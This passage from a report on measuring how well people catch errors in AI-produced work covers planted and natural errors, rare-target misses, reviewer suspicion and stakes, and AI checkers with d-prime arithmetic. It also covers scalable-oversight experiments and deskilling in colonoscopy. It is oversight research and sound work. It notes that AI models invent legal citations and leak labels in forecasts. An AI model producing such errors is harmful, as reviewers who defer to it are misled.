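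Researchers can make planted errors more realistic by copying errors that AI systems have made, as Liu and colleagues did. Misrepresented rulings were the hardest type to plant convincingly, so the team added 300 statements that language models had written about what courts had decided. When the team checked these statements against a legal database, only 42 were correct.

McAleese and colleagues trained AI models to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check that the inserted bugs were not too obvious. Small models struggled, which suggests the alterations were not obvious. Larger models did better, but they may have recognised the bugs themselves rather than signs of tampering.

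Even a realistic error can be easier to find in a short test than in a long document. The legal excerpts typically contained two case citations, whereas the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations in 193 pages. A lawyer who looks up both citations in an excerpt may not look up a thousand in a brief. Including a few full-length documents in the test would show how much less often people catch errors in them.

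### When errors are rare

Liu and colleagues put errors in half of their excerpts from briefs and note that this is not the real rate. At work, errors may be much less common, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people searching images become "disturbingly" inaccurate when their target is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

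The effect may depend on how rare each target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. So an analyst who often sees wrong totals might still overlook a leak if leaks are rare.

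People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they don't expect to find anything, or because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10 and 50 per cent prevalence and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason.

All these experiments used visual search, which is a different task from reading an AI agent's forecast, so the effect may be smaller or larger there. But in Huang and colleagues' model, checking is worth less effort when the AI is usually right, which is another reason to expect the effect.

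When errors are rarer, each flag is also less reliable, even if people check just as well. Suppose the analysts flag 80 per cent of leaky forecasts and 10 per cent of sound ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 forecasts.

| Forecasts with a leak | Leaky forecasts flagged | Sound forecasts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 14% |

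At 2 per cent prevalence, six out of seven flags are false alarms. The head of sales might conclude that the analysts had become worse at their job, although both of their rates are unchanged.

In practice, the rates would probably change too. If misses became four times as common, as in the baggage task, the analysts would miss 16 of the 20 leaky forecasts instead of four. They might also raise fewer false alarms because they expected fewer errors, so a larger share of their flags might be right.

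When experimenters report hit and false-alarm rates separately, readers can calculate how reliable a flag would be at any prevalence. Testing whether the rates themselves change with prevalence requires a group that works at low prevalence. If 2 per cent of forecasts have leaks, an analyst who judges 50 forecasts sees only one leaky one, so it takes 100 analysts to collect 100 verdicts on leaky forecasts. That is enough to compare the group's hit rate with that of analysts who see leaks in half their forecasts.

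### Suspicion and stakes

Participants who know that a study is about errors have reason to expect more of them, which can affect how many they find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter that rarely appeared among similar ones. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained the letter, the students also found it more often in the ordinary displays. A later experiment suggests this happened because the letter seemed more common.

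Being watched may have a similar effect. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found more targets when a camera recorded them, although they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. But in Godlee and colleagues' study, journal reviewers who did not know about the study performed about as well as those who did.

An experimenter could measure the effect of suspicion by telling a random half of the analysts that the study is about errors and the rest only that it is about how people use forecasts. All of them would agree beforehand to be told the full purpose afterwards. If the informed group caught 70 per cent of the leaks and the other group caught 45 per cent, the 45 per cent figure would be the better guide to ordinary work.

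Low stakes could have the opposite effect. Participants may put in less effort than they would at work because no shop depends on their test forecasts. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. But how often a target appeared affected detection more than its reward did.

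High stakes don't guarantee careful checking either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Courts have imposed increasingly severe sanctions for invented citations, yet Liu and colleagues found that the number of filings containing them was still growing. Lawyers often said they hadn't had time to check. As with the law students' memos, we see only the invented citations that remained, so we can't tell what share people caught.

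Experimenters can make the stakes more like those at work by tying participants' pay to what mistakes really cost. If a missed leak costs the retailer ten times as much as an unnecessary recheck, a miss should reduce an analyst's bonus ten times as much as a false alarm. Experimenters can also test two sizes of bonus. If doubling the bonus barely changes the share of errors caught, low stakes are a less likely explanation for the misses, although a bonus can't reproduce every consequence of a mistake at work.

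### Errors in the clean cases

Work that has passed review, such as a published paper, can still contain errors, though experimenters often start from it as if it had none. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in 2,500 published papers on AI. It flagged at least one in 99.2 per cent of them. The researchers examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed that 263 were real mistakes. Most were minor, but if an experiment treated the paper as error-free, correctly reporting any of them could be counted as a false alarm.

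Legal briefs also contain errors that nobody planted. Liu and colleagues used briefs filed before 2022, to avoid text written by AI, and chose briefs from appeal courts because they expected good citations there. Their agent still found more than ten citation errors that the briefs' writers had overlooked. One brief cited volume 216 of a series of court reports instead of volume 276.

A second reader may not be enough to find such errors. McAleese and colleagues had an AI critic review answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Contractors who read the critic's objections agreed that 24 per cent of the answers it objected to deserved a much lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without the critic's help, only 6 per cent received a much lower rating. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers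 the critic objected to, and its objections may have swayed some contractors. But they suggest that two people can easily overlook the same problem.

To find natural errors in the clean cases, an experimenter can run an AI checker over them before the test and have specialists examine whatever it flags. After the test, specialists can re-examine every clean case that a participant rejected, without knowing who rejected it. Re-examining only the rejected cases would make the participants look too good, because natural errors they caught would become hits, while those everyone missed would still count as sound work correctly accepted. The specialists should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the cases that nobody rejected.

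### Newer models make different errors

By the time researchers publish an experiment, people at work may be using a different AI model. The consultants in the brand experiment used GPT-4 in 2023, and the paper appeared in 2026. Newer models don't always make fewer errors, which makes the change in models harder to adjust for.

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted those that referred to a nonexistent case or misnamed a real one. The last column of the table applies each model's error rate to a document with 20 citations.

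| Model | Share of false citations | Expected number among 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | about 25% | 5 |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 6.57% | 1.3 |

The rate of false citations was more than five times as high in late 2025 as in mid-2024, although extrapolating from the first two rows would have predicted almost no false citations by then. All eight models are now old, and lawyers who pay for specialised tools use different ones, so these rates should not be used as estimates for current legal work.

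The false citations may also have become harder to check. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases that many lawyers would recognise, while later models cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones. The count of false citations leaves out real cases that a model misrepresents, so a model with fewer false citations may still make more errors that take careful reading to find.

A catch rate for one type of error will probably stay useful longer than an overall catch rate. If an analyst can recognise leakage in code from one model, they can probably recognise it in similar code from the next. But a new model may leak less often, make other mistakes, or explain its work so fluently that the analyst doesn't open the code. Experimenters should therefore name the model and the date, and collect new natural errors when the model changes. Keeping some old cases in each new test also lets them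 tell whether a change in the score comes from the people or the errors.

### Choosing where the errors come from

Experimenters can obtain flawed work for a test in three ways. They can plant errors, elicit failures such as the label leakage in the employee data, or collect natural errors by having specialists examine ordinary AI output and decide what is wrong with it.

| | Planted errors | Elicited failures | Adjudicated natural errors |
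|---|---|---|---|
| Control | High. The experimenter chooses the type, place and number. | Medium. The experimenter designs the task, but the AI may fail differently each time. | Low. The experimenter can only select from the errors that occur. |
| Realism | Varies with how well they imitate real errors. | The errors are real, but the tasks may be unusually hard. | High, if the sample comes from ordinary work. |
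| Cost | Specialists must confirm that the original work is clean. | Researchers must try out tasks until the AI fails on one. | Specialists must examine a lot of sound work to find a few errors. |

Finding natural errors takes much more work as they become rarer. If 2 per cent of an agent's forecasts contain a leak, specialists must examine about 2,500 forecasts to find 50 leaks. At 20 minutes each, this would take one specialist more than 800 hours.

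Bianchi and colleagues used planted and natural errors to measure different things. To measure their checker's recall, the share of errors it catches, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had written. The checker found 60 per cent of them. They couldn't measure recall on natural errors, because nobody knew how many the checker had missed.

Of the checker's 316 objections to published papers, 83.2 per cent were right. Planted errors alone couldn't provide this figure, known as precision, because an objection to anything other than a planted error might be a false alarm or a natural error that nobody had noticed.

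Together, the two figures give a rough estimate of how many errors the papers contain. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible errors per paper. If 83.2 per cent of these were real, and the real ones were 60 per cent of all the errors, the average paper had about 6.5 errors. As with software faults, this estimate assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

The checker's recall was similar for every type of error, from 54 per cent for wrong cross-references to 67 per cent for mathematical mistakes, so the mix of errors matters little here. Weighting these rates by an estimate of the mix in published papers raises overall recall only from 60 to about 62 per cent.

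These results are for an AI checker, but the same design would work for human reviewers. The analysts could judge some forecasts with planted leaks, to measure how many leaks they catch, and some ordinary forecasts from the agent. Specialists would then decide which of the analysts' objections to the ordinary forecasts were right. Ideally, the specialists would be independent of the experiment, unlike the researchers who judged the 316 flags, who had built the checker.

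### Planting errors in live work

Employers can avoid some of these problems by planting errors in people's everyday work, where the stakes and time pressure are real. Becker and colleagues describe how airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend further training.

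Planting errors may also make people better at finding them. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a T among L-shapes in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of Ts found in the ordinary displays without noticeably increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, that share rose from 68 to 76 per cent.

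The improvement depended on which targets the extra displays contained. In another version, students had to look for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one. Likewise, if a firm planted only leaks, its analysts might find more leaks but miss as many wrong assumptions as before. The firm would then overestimate how well they check in general if it judged them by their leak score.

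Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's team to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

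Planting errors also changes the conditions the employer wants to measure. Suppose an analyst reviews 20 forecasts a week and 2 per cent of them contain a natural error. Planting an error in one forecast a week raises the share with errors to about 7 per cent. The analyst may then check more carefully, in which case the score describes their work only while errors are being planted.

An office also faces a risk that airports don't. Adding a picture of a gun to an X-ray image doesn't put a gun on the plane, but a wrong number in a forecast can reach the head of sales and affect real orders. An employer who plants errors in live work therefore needs several safeguards:

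- Someone must keep a record of every planted error and restore the correct version before the work goes out, whether or not the reviewer noticed the error. No colleague should be able to copy the flawed version in the meantime.
- Urgent or dangerous work should be off limits. A hospital that wants to test how doctors check AI-drafted replies can use copies of old messages instead of planting an error in a reply that a patient is waiting for.
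- Staff should know that the programme exists and how their employer will use the results, but not which items contain planted errors.
- Reviewers should learn that an error was planted only after they have reported it or passed the work on. Until then, they should treat every error they find as real.
- The score should include false alarms. Otherwise, people can protect themselves by rejecting everything.

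Employers should also be careful about judging individuals. An analyst given one planted error a week would see about 50 in a year. If the analyst caught 35, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 60 to over 80 per cent.

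## Should checking ability be tested with AI tools or without them?

An employer who tests whether analysts can find leaks in forecasts has to decide which tools they may use. Suppose the firm has an automated checker that scans the code behind each forecast and assigns a risk score. The analysts catch 91 per cent of the leaks with the checker and 50 per cent without it.

One view is that the 91 per cent is the relevant figure, because professionals check work with tools. A firm that removes the checking tool may be testing for a situation that rarely occurs. Riva and colleagues note that some philosophers think external resources can be part of a person's thinking. They argue that whether an organisation's knowledge is in people or in tools matters less than whether the organisation can access, control, verify and transfer it.

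The opposing view is that a check is independent only if it still works when the AI checking tool fails. The tool may be offline, give a leaky forecast a low risk score, or miss the same leaks as the agent that wrote the forecast because both use the same model. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that an AI system's past accuracy does not guarantee its accuracy in new areas, and that confirming its accuracy there takes "a check that does not rest wholly on the systems being checked".

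Testing with the checker measures how many leaks the firm misses on a normal day, while testing without it measures how many the firm would miss if the checker stopped working. Neither average shows what people do when the checker is wrong, because an analyst who is good at spotting leaks alone may still defer to a mistakenly low risk score.

| What the firm wants to know about | What to give the analysts |
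|---|---|
| A normal day | A representative mix of forecasts, with the checker |
| An outage | New forecasts, without the checker |
| A mistake by the checker | Forecasts that the checker scores wrongly, with its scores shown |
| An error that the agent and the checker share | Leaky forecasts that both systems treat as sound, with all the usual tools |

A test without AI can still allow other tools. Gan and Gan recommend specifying what information reviewers would still have if the checker failed. The analysts could keep the code, a spreadsheet and a statistics textbook, and refit the model without the last 26 weeks of data. Taking these away would make the test harder without making it more like an AI outage.

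Removing the checker doesn't make the remaining evidence independent, though. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer and a second AI model may rely on the same incorrect reference material. If the firm's handbook recommends choosing test weeks at random, an analyst and an AI that both follow it will approve the same bad forecasts.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, has often tested people with AI help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard multiple-choice questions by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from exams in many subjects, and others were about a long story and had a time limit. They based the design on Cotra's "sandwiching" proposal, in which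 a model knows more than the participants but less than the experts who can judge the result.

The instructions warned participants that the assistant rarely contradicted itself, so one mistake could shape its later answers. The instructions also suggested resetting the assistant several times and searching the story for any passage it quoted. Searching the story is the more independent check, because a reset assistant may repeat the mistake.

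Bowman and colleagues found that people with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. To beat the assistant, they must have rejected some of its wrong answers or got better ones by asking differently. This supports testing people and tools together, since you couldn't have predicted the result from their separate scores. But the models are now very old, and an overall score doesn't show how people respond to a wrong answer.

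A newer experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), gave people 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions the AI got right, but produced no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

Separate scores are useful even to a firm that cares only about joint performance. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI was more accurate than people when its confidence was high and less accurate when its confidence was low. A firm needs to know both accuracies to decide which cases to send to people. Riva and colleagues also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person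 or the AI working alone. A firm that tests only the combination can't tell whether the AI would have done better without the person.

### How much the checker adds

Gan and Gan propose a way to separate the checker's contribution from that of the people using it. The same people judge new cases with and without the checker, and the experimenter also scores the checker alone. For each of these three tests, the experimenter calculates and squares d′, a measure of the ability to tell flawed work from sound work.

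Squaring makes the scores additive. If a reviewer could average four equally good, independent readings of how suspicious a forecast is, the random error would halve, so d′ would double and d′² would quadruple. Four times the evidence gives four times the d′². If the people and the checker supply independent evidence and people make full use of both, then

d′² with the checker = d′² of the people alone + d′² of the checker alone

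In Gan and Gan's example, people have a d′ of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker. The checker raises the squared d′ from about 2.71 to 8.96, an increase of 6.25. The checker's own d′ is the square root of that increase, 2.5.

A real test might find that people reach only 2.6 with this checker. The square of 2.6 is 6.76, so the checker would add about 4.05 instead of 6.25, a shortfall of about 2.20.

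| | d′ | d′² | Errors caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.645 | 2.71 | 50% |
| Checker alone | 2.5 | 6.25 | 80% |
| People with the checker, using all the evidence | 2.993 | 8.96 | 91% |
| People with the checker, in the supposed test | 2.6 | 6.76 | 83% |

In the hypothetical test, people using the checker barely do better than the checker alone. The firm gains little from paying for human review, even though its analysts can catch half the errors without help.

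The shortfall could arise because people and the checker use some of the same evidence. If both flag a forecast only when its reported error looks too low, the second warning adds little. More training in spotting other signs of a leak could reduce this overlap. The shortfall could also arise because people give up good judgements of their own when the checker's score contradicts them. Fixing that would require changing how people use the score.

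We can't tell from the size of the shortfall which of these is responsible. If random errors in the people's and the checker's judgements were correlated at about 0.4, overlap could explain the whole shortfall, even if people combined the evidence perfectly. To find out, an experimenter could ask people to rate each forecast before they see the checker's score. Comparing these first ratings with the checker's scores would show how much the two overlap, and comparing them with people's final ratings would show how often people deferred to the checker.

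The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The people and the checker provide independent evidence.
- Suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for flawed and sound work.
- The checker gives a graded score. A simple pass or fail discards information, so part of any shortfall would come from the coarse output.
- People try equally hard in both tests. If they concentrate more without the checker, it will seem to add less than it does.

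The estimate also needs many cases. With 100 leaky and 100 sound forecasts in each of the three tests, the shortfall would have a standard error of about 2, so a result of 2.20 could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many forecasts.

Testing the checker alone can also reveal a failure that no one has noticed. If the firm repeats the test on current forecasts and the checker's d′ falls, the checker may have stopped working properly, for example because the agent has started writing code in a form the checker was not built to read.

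### A simulated firm that stops practising

A good checker can also change how well people perform without it. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that decides how much practice and training to pay for, given the harm from missed errors. People in the simulation lose 15 per cent of their skill each period unless they practise or train. The organisation foresees this loss and bears the full cost of errors.

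The table shows simulated results, not measurements from real workplaces, for three checkers after a long uninterrupted period. The middle row shows the organisation from the d′² example.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
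| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Tests with and without the checker would rank the three organisations in opposite orders. The most informative checker leaves so few errors for skilled people to catch that practice is no longer worthwhile. When that checker fails, people catch little more than the 12.6 per cent of errors they would catch with no training for the task.

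The organisation's choice is sensible by its own standard. Over a long simulated history, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the most informative checker and 15.0 per cent with the least informative one. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 per cent with the most informative checker and 23.0 per cent with the least informative. A retailer that can tolerate an occasional bad order might accept that trade, but a hospital might not.

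A low score without the checker is also less worrying if the firm can delay its forecasts until the checker is back or accept more false alarms in the meantime. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent increases detection at the start of the failure from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. If retraining takes four periods to work and people lose 10 per cent of their skill in each, the firm must start with about 37 per cent more skill than it needs.

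Some regulators make this choice for employers. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and pass an operating test every year. Airline pilots need at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. Regulators need a test to find out what people can still do, because counts of shifts or landings only show that they have practised.

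### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

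Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

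The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen patients with fewer adenomas.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. It was also unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to be examined with or without AI.

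Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the later examinations with AI, also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked better than it was in earlier trials because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI, which is another reason for caution.

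Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made them less motivated and focused when they worked without it. As with the analysts who miss a leak, the doctors may have found fewer growths because they tried less hard.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and found no clear loss of skill. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

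| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. But the data for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

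The results from Poland and Norway can both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after people stop using AI. The studies also used different outcomes. In the Norwegian study, doctors estimated polyp size by eye and did not need laboratory confirmation that the polyps were adenomas.

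People in other jobs may keep some of the benefit of an AI tool when it fails. Riva and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who kept part of their productivity gains during outages of an AI assistant.

### Verified but not understood

Some people would want human judgement even if the checker never failed. Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is better than people at the core tasks of science. They call a finding verified if someone has checked it by methods scientists accept, such as repeating the experiment or running a formal proof through a computer. They call it understood only if people can also explain, defend and challenge it.

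In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct even when nobody knows why the result holds. Heidari and Mohseni compare this confirmation to hearing the result from a reliable source.

Scientists have always relied on results they don't understand themselves, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that someone else usually understands those results and can answer questions about them. With an AI's result, there may be no such person. Heidari and Mohseni would still let people use verified findings, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works. But they want researchers to state in a paper whether any human can explain an AI's result, and to disclose when later work relies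 on an unexplained one.

One proposal is to test understanding in settings where researchers already have to defend their work, such as examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. Researchers could use AI for much of the work, as long as they could defend it without AI.

However, someone who can explain a result may still miss an error in it. A mathematician, for example, may understand the main idea of a proof and overlook a faulty step that Lean would reject.

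Understanding is most useful for errors the tool does not check for. A program can verify that a sales forecast was fitted without the last 26 weeks of data, which are kept for testing. It may still pass a model that uses the number of items customers later returned, which isn't known when the forecast is made. An analyst who knows only that the model passed has no reason to object, but one who understands why the test weeks must be kept apart could see that the returns cause the same problem.
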